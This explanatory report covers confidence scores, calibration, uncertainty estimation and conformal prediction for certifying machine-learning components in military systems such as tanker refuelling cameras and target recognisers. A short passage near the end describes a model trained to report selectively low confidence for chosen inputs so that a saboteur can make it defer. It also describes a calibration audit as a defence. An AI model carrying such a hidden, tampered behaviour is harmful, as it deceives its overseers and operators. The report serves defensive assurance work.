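# Confidence estimates and certification for machine learning in safety-critical defence systems

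## What approval means for a learned component, and why confidence matters

In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to example data instead of writing it out as rules. Armed forces want to use the resulting software components, called learned components, to recognise targets, detect other aircraft and control flight. If a component's failure could kill someone, an authority must decide whether it may enter service. During operation, a person or another piece of software must decide whether to act on each of its outputs. Confidence estimates inform both decisions, but an estimate that supports one may be nearly useless for the other.

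In air-to-air refuelling, a tanker aircraft lowers a rigid pipe, the boom, towards a receiver aircraft flying close behind it. Airbus Defence and Space already has a certified system that steers the boom automatically. In *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, three of the company's engineers, de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart (2025), describe a hypothetical addition to this system as an illustration. The addition is a neural network that finds the receiver in the tanker's camera images. For each image, the network returns a box around the aircraft, its type (F-15 or F-16) and a confidence score, a number indicating how likely that particular output is to be right. The requirements limit the network's use to clear and cloudy skies over sea and desert.

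An authority must approve or reject the network as a whole before it flies. This release decision comes up again after every change, such as retraining the network to recognise a third type of aircraft. In flight, each image requires an in-use decision: the boom controller can use the box, discard it, or defer to the human refuelling operator. Nguyen, Khosla and colleagues' patent, *Aerial Refueling Systems and Methods*, describes a method that would help here, since it estimates the receiver's position and orientation from a camera image and outputs an uncertainty value for that estimate. In a civil parallel, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adds a check, adapted from satellite navigation, to reject faulty position estimates during a landing, and evaluates the pipeline on a dataset of runway images.

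The authority decides whether to release the network before seeing any of the images the network will process in service. The in-use decision concerns a single image that nobody has tested.

### Assurance, certification and the operating conditions

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) points out in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021) that poor assurance may lead a force to field a system before it is safe, or to hold back a good one until the opportunity has passed. Engineers set out the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Dstl advises them to look for evidence against the system as well, and suspects that anyone who finds none has not looked hard enough.

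Certification is narrower. It is an authority's formal finding that a product meets its requirements, but learned components often have no requirements to be measured against. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from the UK regulator of military flying, allows for applicants who cannot show compliance because no suitable standard exists. They must still argue from the basic regulatory principles in a safety case, gather evidence through trials and analysis, and keep looking for counter-evidence once the system is in service.

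Any approval holds only for an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the component is meant to work. The fullest definition is in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. EASA has since put a proposed successor out for comment. The definition covers the range of each operating parameter, how often its values occur, and how parameters depend on one another. For the refuelling camera, the parameters include sky, terrain and the receiver's roll angle relative to the tanker. Writing such a list is hard, and researchers at the German Aerospace Center complain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) that developers get no further guidance on how to do it.

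Aviation authorities want more evidence when a failure could do more harm. *Formal and Practical Elements* (2023) describes how engineers break the aircraft down into subsystems, list the functions of each, and work out how severe the consequences would be if a function failed. The severity determines the development assurance level, which is the grade of rigour the developers must meet. The level is A if failure would be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if it would have no effect on safety.

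De Cacqueray and colleagues give the refuelling network level D. They give level E to a second hypothetical component, a recogniser that picks out tanks, missile launchers and other targets for a drone's human operator. The recogniser gets this grade because the method grades hazards arising from the aircraft and its systems, and a person stands between the recogniser and any decision, although its mistakes could end in a strike on the wrong people. The engineers still recommend a full assurance process for it because the mission depends on it.

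### Why conventional software approval does not fit

To get conventional airborne software approved, engineers write system requirements, refine them into detailed software requirements, and write code that can be traced line by line to a requirement. They derive tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

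*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, explains why a neural network's detailed behaviour cannot be traced to written requirements. That behaviour comes from the training data and depends on the network's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, and no one can match a given weight to a requirement it serves. Coverage is also a poor measure of how well a network has been tested. A conventional program runs different code for different inputs, whereas a typical network puts every input through the same arithmetic, which involves every neuron. One photograph of an F-15 can therefore yield 100% coverage without showing how the network will treat the next photograph.

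As Bezzecchi and colleagues stress, a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs, but there is no human-written rule against which to check its response. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements. Pictures of cats, for example, show what the model should count as a cat. The refuelling requirements specify an "F-16", but the training images determine how much of an F-16 must be visible behind the boom before it counts, without anyone writing this down.

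Nobody can test conventional software exhaustively either. The Military Aviation Authority calls it infeasible to verify correct behaviour in all foreseeable conditions for any complex programmable device. For conventional software, the disciplined path from requirement to code makes up for the limits of testing. A learned component lacks much of that path, so the case for it depends more on test statistics and on the surrounding system. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, add that traditional safety engineering also relied on a responsible human to fall back on, deterministic behaviour and well-defined surroundings, and that AI systems undermine all of these.

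### Three things called confidence

Documents on this subject use the word "confidence" for at least three things. One is the score on a single output, such as the 0.97 that the refuelling network might attach to a box. These scores are calibrated if, for example, outputs scored 0.97 are right 97% of the time. Calibration depends on how engineers build and test the scoring method.

Confidence can also mean statistical confidence in a measured failure rate. Suppose the network misplaces the receiver in 1 of 50 test images. The measured rate is 2%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to nearly 11%. With 20 failures in 1,000 images, the measured rate is still 2%, but the interval narrows to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%. The Military Aviation Authority means this kind of confidence when it wants performance targets demonstrated to a level that matches the risk of failure.

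The third is confidence that the whole safety argument is sound. Kelly (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, uses a criterion from UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, that an argument is valid if evidence supports every claim and the evidence is valid. Confidence in that validity can rise or fall while a system is in service. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) formally describes a safety case as a basis for computing confidence values over it, and links those values to evidence from the model and from operation.

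Regulators do not always distinguish these meanings of "confidence". EASA defines development assurance as planned work to show, to "an adequate level of confidence", that developers have found and corrected their errors, which is confidence in an argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration wants applicants to address "expected error" and "level of confidence" as separate properties of a model. It describes level of confidence as a statistical assessment of how good the model's output calculation is, which could refer to either a single output or the model's general record.

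The refuelling camera shows how much the three can differ. If an F-16 carrying equipment that appears in none of the training images flies above a glittering sea, the network may draw its box around a reflection and attach a score of 0.97, although nobody has measured its failure rate in such scenes. Something similar happened to the US Air Force. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reports that an experimental recogniser first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time while its stated confidence was 90%. These are round figures from a talk, with no count of trials, but the gap is wide even with a generous margin of error.

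The opposite happens in routine operation when the boom swings across the picture, hiding most of the receiver, and the score drops to 0.4. Even if thousands of earlier tests have measured the overall failure rate precisely and the safety case is excellent, this box is still doubtful, and the boom controller needs a low score.

Statistics that look good can also be part of a bad argument. Suppose the developers report 10,000 test images and a very narrow interval. If the images come from flight-test video at 25 frames a second, they cover less than seven minutes of flying, and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The formula for the interval assumes independent trials, so the interval is narrower than the data justify. If the images come from a simulator that draws clouds badly, the interval may be correct for simulated clouds but may not hold for real ones.

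A safety argument can, however, be strong even with little statistical evidence. If conventionally built software stops the boom whenever the reported position jumps or strays outside a safe region, many of the network's errors do little harm, and the safety case can still hold when the failure rate is known only roughly. Both Dstl and the Military Aviation Authority favour such designs, though Dstl notes that a system that spends most of its time stopped in a safe state is not much use.

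### Two kinds of uncertainty, and a moving target

A low confidence score can have either of two causes, which call for different remedies. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the situation itself, such as rain on the lens or a receiver half hidden by the boom. More training images would not restore the missing detail, though a second camera might. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, as when an aircraft or background is absent from its training data, and more data of the right kind reduces it. Rueß and Burton list sensor noise and the approximations of learning among the sources of uncertainty in such systems. They also single out conditions that the designers never thought to specify. These are the hardest to address in a safety case, because no one has collected data or written requirements for them.

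Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a component and the data it receives in use. Most of the reassurance from testing holds only if there is no such shift. EASA defines generalisation, the ability to do well on unseen data, only for data from the same distribution as the training set.

The shift can be as ordinary as a change in how often each situation occurs, because an overall failure rate is an average across situations, weighted by their frequency. Suppose the network fails on 1% of images over sea and 9% over desert. A test set split evenly between them gives a failure rate of 5%, but a squadron that flies nine-tenths of its sorties over desert will see 8.2%. A larger test set with the same even split would estimate the 5% more precisely without bringing it closer to the squadron's rate. *CUBICS* (2026) addresses this problem with a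 framework that estimates performance in each situation from field data, so that engineers can see where they have plenty of evidence and where they have little. Figures for Maven, the US military's targeting platform, suggest how far performance in some conditions can fall below the average. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly overall but fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

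### What defence adds

Refuelling is a fairly easy case because the receiver's pilot wants the camera to find the aircraft, whereas in target recognition the target belongs to an opponent with every reason to fool the network. De Cacqueray and colleagues mention decoys that mimic real targets and jammers that disrupt infrared sensors. EASA distinguishes evasion, where an attacker alters the inputs so that the model errs, from poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data or the model. Both make test results a weaker guide to performance in use, because the failure rate is measured on inputs that were not chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses, and an opponent looks for those weaknesses. Plain concealment also works. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because of camouflage.

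Secrecy on the customer's side also weakens the evidence. If the customer cannot disclose how and where the system will fly, the developer has to guess at the operational design domain, and a wrong guess affects the training data, the test data and the robustness requirements. Real images are scarce in any case. Developers of driverless cars can photograph pedestrians from every angle, but, as Defense One observes, pictures of Russian or Chinese surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get. Developers fill the gap with synthetic images, and the safety case then needs an additional argument that those images resemble real ones closely enough.

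Conditions also change faster in defence than in civil aviation. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026) contrasts platforms that governments procure over decades with AI models that must change within days or hours. Each change requires a new decision about whether to release the model. A unit that meets a new decoy may need a retrained recogniser within the week, while the safety case still contains test results for the old weights.

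## What the mathematics of confidence scores guarantees

Retraining a recogniser also changes its confidence scores, so engineers have to check them again. In measurement science, the score would count as part of the result. Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, call a measurement incomplete if it comes without a stated uncertainty. A neural network can produce a score for every image with almost no extra computation. How much engineers can prove about the score depends on how they compute it and on how closely the images the system encounters in use resemble the ones they used to check it.

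### From an image to a score

The last layer of a classifying network produces one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The usual confidence score is the largest softmax probability. If the refuelling network's logit for F-16 exceeds its logit for F-15 by 3.5, the score is 0.97.

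A softmax score mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, for instance when the boom hides so much of the receiving aircraft that it could be either type. It is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty, because the probabilities must add up to one over the classes the network was built with. If the refuelling network is shown a third type of aircraft, it still divides all the probability between F-15 and F-16, and may assign nearly all of it to one of them.

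The score can also be wrong for familiar aircraft. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared an old 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on small photographs in 100 classes. The old network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. They trace this overconfidence to the training penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training can still reduce the penalty by pushing the probabilities towards one, without a matching rise in accuracy on new images. Network designs have changed since 2017, so engineers have to measure the gap for each new network.

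### Calibration and its measures

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the score. Hardly any two images receive exactly the same score, so nobody can check this condition value by value. Engineers instead sort $n$ test outputs into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by score, and compare each bin's accuracy with its average score. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

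$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model's 1,000 outputs are grouped into two bins by confidence score. The 800 outputs in the first bin have an average score of 0.95 and are right 92% of the time, while the 200 in the second average 0.60 and are right 45% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by each bin's share of the outputs, which here is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.054. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.15.

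A model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence scores don't help users judge individual outputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) points out that a model which ignores its input and always reports the base rate is perfectly calibrated. If the refuelling network is right on 95% of images and its developers replace every score with 0.95, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the boom controller then receives the same score for a clear view of the receiver as for a reflection on the sea. The authority learns only the network's accuracy, which it already had from the test results, and the controller gets no help with any particular image. To help the controller, the scores must also be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones, which ECE does not measure.

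Binning can also hide errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a model whose scores are all very close to 0.5, although each exact score always has the same outcome. Its true calibration error is 0.5. When the scores are sorted into two bins, the errors within each bin cancel and the measured expected calibration error (ECE) is almost zero.

Estimating even the binned error takes a lot of data. For a fixed set of bins, the same paper proves that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true binned error is no more than the measured one plus $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$. At 95% confidence and with 1,000 independent test images, this margin is 0.077, so a measured ECE of 0.02 shows only that the true error is below about 0.10. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes about 60,000 images. The bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of data. For the unbinned error of a continuously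 varying score, the paper proves that no useful bound of this kind exists.

The most popular way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest training penalty on a fresh set of labelled images. With $T = 2$, the logit gap of 3.5 shrinks to 1.75 and the score of 0.97 falls to 0.85. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Accuracy figures from earlier tests therefore remain valid after the adjustment.

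Temperature scaling does harm when the network makes no mistakes on the calibration images. The best-fitting temperature is then zero, which pushes every confidence score to one. This can easily happen when the calibration set is small, as it often is for military targets. A simple remedy is to forbid temperatures below one, so that the adjustment can only lower confidence.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a bad ranking in a two-class network. If a reflection scores 0.97 and a real F-16 scores 0.90, the reflection scores higher at every temperature. More generally, an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores cannot repair errors in that order (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*). Temperature scaling also has no guarantee of low ECE that holds for all data. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a cruder method, which replaces each score with the observed accuracy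 in its bin, does have one. Its expected ECE is at most $\sqrt{K/2n}$ for $K$ bins and $n$ images, or 0.07 with ten bins and 1,000 images, but all outputs in the same bin receive the same score.

### Estimating what the model has not learned

Several methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much a model's predictions would change if training had gone differently. The most direct is a deep ensemble, in which engineers train several networks on the same task from different random starting points, average their probabilities, and measure how much their predictions differ.

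Suppose an ensemble of five processes two images. For a receiver behind a rain-streaked lens, all five networks give F-16 a probability of 0.6. For an unfamiliar aircraft, three networks give F-16 a probability of 0.99 and two give it 0.01. The average is 0.6 both times. Entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread, separates the two cases:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + I$$

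Here $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the sum is the average entropy of the $M$ separate predictions, which represents aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder $I$, called mutual information, represents epistemic uncertainty. The total is about 0.97 bits for both images, but all of it is aleatoric for the rainy image, while 0.89 bits are epistemic for the unfamiliar aircraft. However, if all five networks have learned the same wrong shortcut from the same data, they will agree on the wrong answer and $I$ will be near zero.

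Monte Carlo dropout uses one network to imitate an ensemble. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's units at each training step. Engineers leave it on after deployment, run the same image through the network several times, and treat the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes the approximation as coarse and warns that it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. The estimate also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers choose.

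Both methods approximate a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Bayes' theorem gives the distribution of weights $\theta$ after training on data $D$:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The prediction is an average over all plausible weights, which nobody can calculate exactly for a network with millions of weights. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) describes the two usual approximations. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the weights during training. The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, because it takes a finished network and estimates how sharply the training penalty rises as the weights move away from their final values. This requires a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or 400 trillion entries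 for 20 million weights, so engineers have to approximate the matrix as well.

There is some evidence that these methods measure what they are meant to. In image experiments, *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found that estimated epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on data very unlike the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

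Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in one calculation. In the standard form, the network outputs evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes. With $S = \sum_k (e_k + 1)$, the probability of class $k$ is $(e_k+1)/S$ and the uncertainty is $K/S$. If the refuelling network outputs 29 units of evidence for each type, both probabilities are 0.5 and the uncertainty is 2/60, or 0.03, which means the image is ambiguous but of a familiar kind. If it outputs no evidence for either type, both probabilities are still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 1.

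Evidential networks appeal to armed forces that have little data and limited computing power. DAIS's *Uncertainty-Aware Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a summary of US-UK defence research, proposes using them for target classification, so that the system can warn commanders when conditions have changed too much for it to be reliable. The paper reports that the networks detected unfamiliar test samples in many applications, and that accuracy rose when they left the most uncertain cases to someone else. The tests used simulated and academic data, and DAIS wants military datasets for the next stage.

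The theory behind the evidential number is weak. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) trained evidential networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy improved with more data, but the supposed epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The paper also proves that this uncertainty would remain constant even with infinite data, so it does not measure a lack of data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses the technique to model clicks on search results, repeats the advice to treat it as a useful heuristic. The number may still rank images sensibly, and developers could test for that, but a safety case should not present it as a measurement of missing knowledge.

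### Distance from the training data

Out-of-distribution detectors look for inputs unlike the training data. A common kind works on features, the list of numbers that a network computes just before its logits. Engineers record the average features $\mu_c$ of each class in the training set, along with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describing how the features normally vary. For a new image $x$ with features $e(x)$, they calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

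$$d(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

The matrix gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training images vary little. The detector flags an image if its distance exceeds a threshold. The method is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Feature-based detectors can fail because their features come from a network trained for another purpose. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network had not learned the features that separate cats from dogs, because it did not need them to tell cats from trucks, so the dogs' features resembled those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector achieved an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image receives a higher anomaly score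 than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. A recogniser trained to separate tanks from missile launchers might fail in the same way with a bulldozer or a decoy tank.

Li and colleagues then tested how well a better detector could separate familiar from unfamiliar images using the same features. They trained a simple classifier on features of both, although a real detector never has the unfamiliar images to train on, and it still could not separate them cleanly on the harder datasets. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most informative features raised the AUROC by over ten percentage points on average. But the best features for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image were poor for another, so engineers would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

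Detectors based on the logits flag images that the network cannot clearly assign to one known class. They therefore miss unfamiliar objects that receive a high score and raise false alarms over familiar but ambiguous ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the gap between the largest logit and the others. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this reduced by 2.26% the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted, compared with the plain softmax score. The gain is useful but does not answer the objection of Li and colleagues, because the logits are calculated from the same features.

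### What the methods cost on board

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a comparison of methods for engineering simulations, used 20 passes for dropout and five networks for its ensemble. The table is based on those two settings, which are treated as typical.

| Method | Networks trained and stored | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, with or without temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
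| Evidential network | 1 | 1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 1, plus class averages and a matrix | 1, plus a short calculation |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 5 |
| Bayesian network (variational or Laplace) | 1, plus a distribution over its weights | usually several |

Suppose the refuelling camera takes 25 frames a second and one pass through the model takes 10 milliseconds. A single pass fits into the 40 milliseconds between frames, but five in a row take 50 milliseconds and 20 take 200, by which time five more frames have arrived. Parallel processors shorten the delay but add weight and use power. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) describes the delay as often prohibitive for real-time uses such as driving.

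Using fewer passes makes the estimate noisier. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* puts the sampling error of the estimated spread at about 16% for 20 dropout passes and 35% for five ensemble members. An ensemble can also be too large for a device's memory. In the microcontroller tests in *TCUQ* (2025), an ensemble for classifying small photographs did not fit on the smaller device.

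Single-pass methods also vary in speed. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) timed several on photographs of dogs. A plain classifier and a basic evidential network each took 52 seconds to process the set. An evidential variant that also estimates how densely the training data surround each input took 264 seconds. DUQ, a distance-based method, also took 52 seconds, but each round of training took 248 seconds, compared with 36 for the plain classifier. The extra computation for training is done on the ground, but it slows retraining.

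### Conformal prediction

None of these scores guarantees how often the output will be right. Conformal prediction adds such a guarantee by replacing the single answer with a set of answers. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies this method to finding runways in camera images, and lists the lack of statistical certificates as a drawback of ensembles and dropout.

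The most common version, split conformal prediction, requires a trained network and a calibration set not used in training. Suppose the developers of the refuelling network have 999 calibration images with known receiver positions, and want to miss the true position at most 5% of the time.

1. For each image, they measure the distance in pixels between the network's estimate and the true position.
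2. They sort the 999 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 950th smallest as the cut-off. Suppose it is 12 pixels.
4. In service, they draw a circle with a radius of 12 pixels around each new estimate.

The proof starts by adding the new image's error to the 999 calibration errors, making 1,000. If the new image is no different in kind from the calibration images, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. The circle contains the true position exactly when the new error is among the 950 smallest, which has a probability of 950/1,000, or 95%. In general, with $n$ calibration cases and a target error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest calibration error, where the brackets mean rounding up. Ties between errors can only raise the coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the truth.

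The same method works for class labels. Engineers can define the error as one minus the softmax probability of the true class. If the cut-off is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.2. An image scored 0.55 for tank, 0.35 for missile launcher and 0.10 for truck yields the set "tank or missile launcher".

The proof does not depend on how good the network is. A poor network has large calibration errors, so its circles are wide and its prediction sets are large, but the coverage is still 95%. Small error targets require many calibration cases. A 5% target needs at least 19 cases for a finite cut-off, and a target of one in a million needs at least 999,999.

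The proof depends on exchangeability, the condition that the joint probability of the calibration cases and the new case is the same in any order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this condition, but calibration frames from a single sunny flight and a new frame from a later flight do not, because the calibration frames resemble one another more than they resemble the new one.

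The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets, whereas an authority approves a system calibrated on one of them. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives the distribution of actual coverage across calibration sets, which for 999 cases and a 5% target error rate is Beta(950, 50). Coverage will lie between about 93.6% and 96.3% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99 cases, the range widens to about 90% to 98%.

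### Average and conditional coverage

The guarantee is also an average over images. Suppose 90% of cases are in clear weather, where the 12-pixel circle contains the receiver 99% of the time, and 10% are in fog, where it does so 59% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95, so the 95% guarantee holds even though a tanker crew in fog has a circle that misses the receiver about two times in five.

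The boom controller would want conditional coverage, a 95% guarantee for each particular image:

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X = x) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every } x,$$

where $X$ is the image, $Y$ the true position and $C(X)$ the set. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no method can provide this usefully if inputs vary continuously and nothing is assumed about their distribution. Imagine adding to the world a one-in-a-billion chance of one specific image, with the receiver at some arbitrary position. The calibration set will almost certainly not contain that image, so the method will behave as it did before. Yet the guarantee has to hold for it, so the set for that image must contain the arbitrary position at least 95% of the time. The same goes for every other position and every other image, and a set that nearly always contains everything is of no use.

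Engineers can achieve coverage for groups of images, such as those showing clear weather or fog, by defining the groups before calibrating and giving each its own cut-off. If 99 of the calibration images show fog, the fog cut-off is the 95th smallest error among them. It might be 40 pixels, in which case the crew would know how little the camera can see. However, the system must be able to recognise fog in flight. Each group also needs enough calibration images, and dividing 999 images by sky, terrain and aircraft type soon leaves only a handful in each group. The average can still hide poor coverage in any condition the engineers did not list.

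### Changed conditions and deliberate opponents

Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover extensions of conformal prediction, some of which relax exchangeability, though conformal risk control still requires it. This method extends the guarantee from the probability of missing the truth to other kinds of loss, such as the fraction of the receiver that lies outside the box. Engineers enlarge the boxes until the average loss on the calibration images is slightly below the target. With a 5% target and 999 calibration images, the average must be at most 49/999, or about 4.9%, for a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the boxes grow. The expected loss on a new image is then at most 5%, provided the image is exchangeable with the calibration images.

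Weighted conformal prediction allows the mix of inputs to change, as long as the relation between input and truth stays the same. It weights each calibration case by how common that kind of input is in service relative to calibration. If fog rises from 10% of images to 50%, each fog image counts five times and each clear one about 0.56 times, and the cut-off moves towards the larger fog errors. The engineers have to know these ratios or estimate them well. If the calibration set contains no fog, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

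Online conformal prediction adjusts the error level as results come in. One common rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the error level used for the set at time $t$, $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if that set missed the truth and 0 if not, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. After a miss the sets grow, and after a success they shrink slightly. The long-run miss rate approaches the target however the data change, but someone must supply the true answer after each prediction. *ELLIPSE* (2026), on robot navigation, rejects the method for this reason, because the true answers would typically have to come from human annotators. A tanker learns the receiver's position when the boom makes contact. A target recogniser's operators may learn what they saw days later or never. A long-run average also permits 50 misses in 1,000 decisions to fall in the same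 engagement.

The conformal proof depends on the new case's error being equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, which is no longer true when an adversary chooses the inputs. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that, under exchangeability, the new case has no special status among the calibration data. An opponent, however, selects the new case because the recogniser gets it wrong. Suppose an opponent can try 100 camouflage patterns against a copy of the recogniser, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaving the true label out of the prediction set. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the opponent then paints a successful pattern on every vehicle, the 95% coverage measured on ordinary vehicles no longer applies.

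The extensions offer limited help against an opponent. Risk control, like the basic method, requires exchangeability. Weighting requires engineers to know how often the opponent will use each kind of input, and a new pattern may resemble nothing in the calibration set. The online guarantee holds even when an opponent chooses the sequence of inputs, but only in the long run and only if operators discover mistakes, which decoys are designed to prevent.

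Someone with access to the model can attack the scores directly. Rabanser shows that a model's owner can train it to report low confidence for selected inputs or groups of users while it remains accurate overall. In a military system, a saboteur could use this to make a recogniser defer to its operator whenever a certain vehicle appears. Rabanser's defence includes a calibration audit, which compares scores with accuracy on a reference dataset. If the reference images include that vehicle, the audit reveals the tampering because the model identifies the vehicle correctly far more often than its scores imply.

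## How a confidence score becomes a go or no-go rule

An audit can show that a recogniser's scores match its accuracy, but someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the system acts. That threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the boom controller steers by a misplaced box, the boom may hit the receiver, whereas if it discards a correct box, the boom backs off and the tanker loses some time.

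### A threshold from two costs

Let $p$ be the probability that the box is right. Acting on a wrong box costs $W$, withholding action on a right one costs $M$, and correct decisions cost nothing. On average, acting costs $(1-p)W$ and withholding costs $pM$, so the controller should act when

$$(1-p)W < pM, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{W}{W+M}.$$

With $W = 100$ and $M = 10$, the threshold is 100/110, or about 0.91. Only the ratio of $W$ to $M$ matters, so engineers can measure both in any common unit. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that it can be best to act as if the less likely possibility were true. A bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, and the boom controller should discard a box that is 85% likely to be right. $W$ and $M$ can also vary from case to case. The bank's loss grows with the size of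 the payment, and the harm from a mistaken strike depends on who is near the target.

Engineers who choose the threshold with the highest accuracy also decide, perhaps without noticing, how bad each kind of mistake is. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) show in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that accuracy treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad, which puts the threshold at 0.5. They used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024 and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them.

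### Adding referral

The boom controller can also defer to the refuelling operator. Suppose this costs $D$ whether or not the box is right, and the operator always decides correctly. Referral is cheaper than acting when $D < (1-p)W$, and cheaper than withholding when $D < pM$. The controller should therefore

- act if $p > 1 - D/W$,
- withhold if $p < D/M$,
- refer the box to the operator otherwise.

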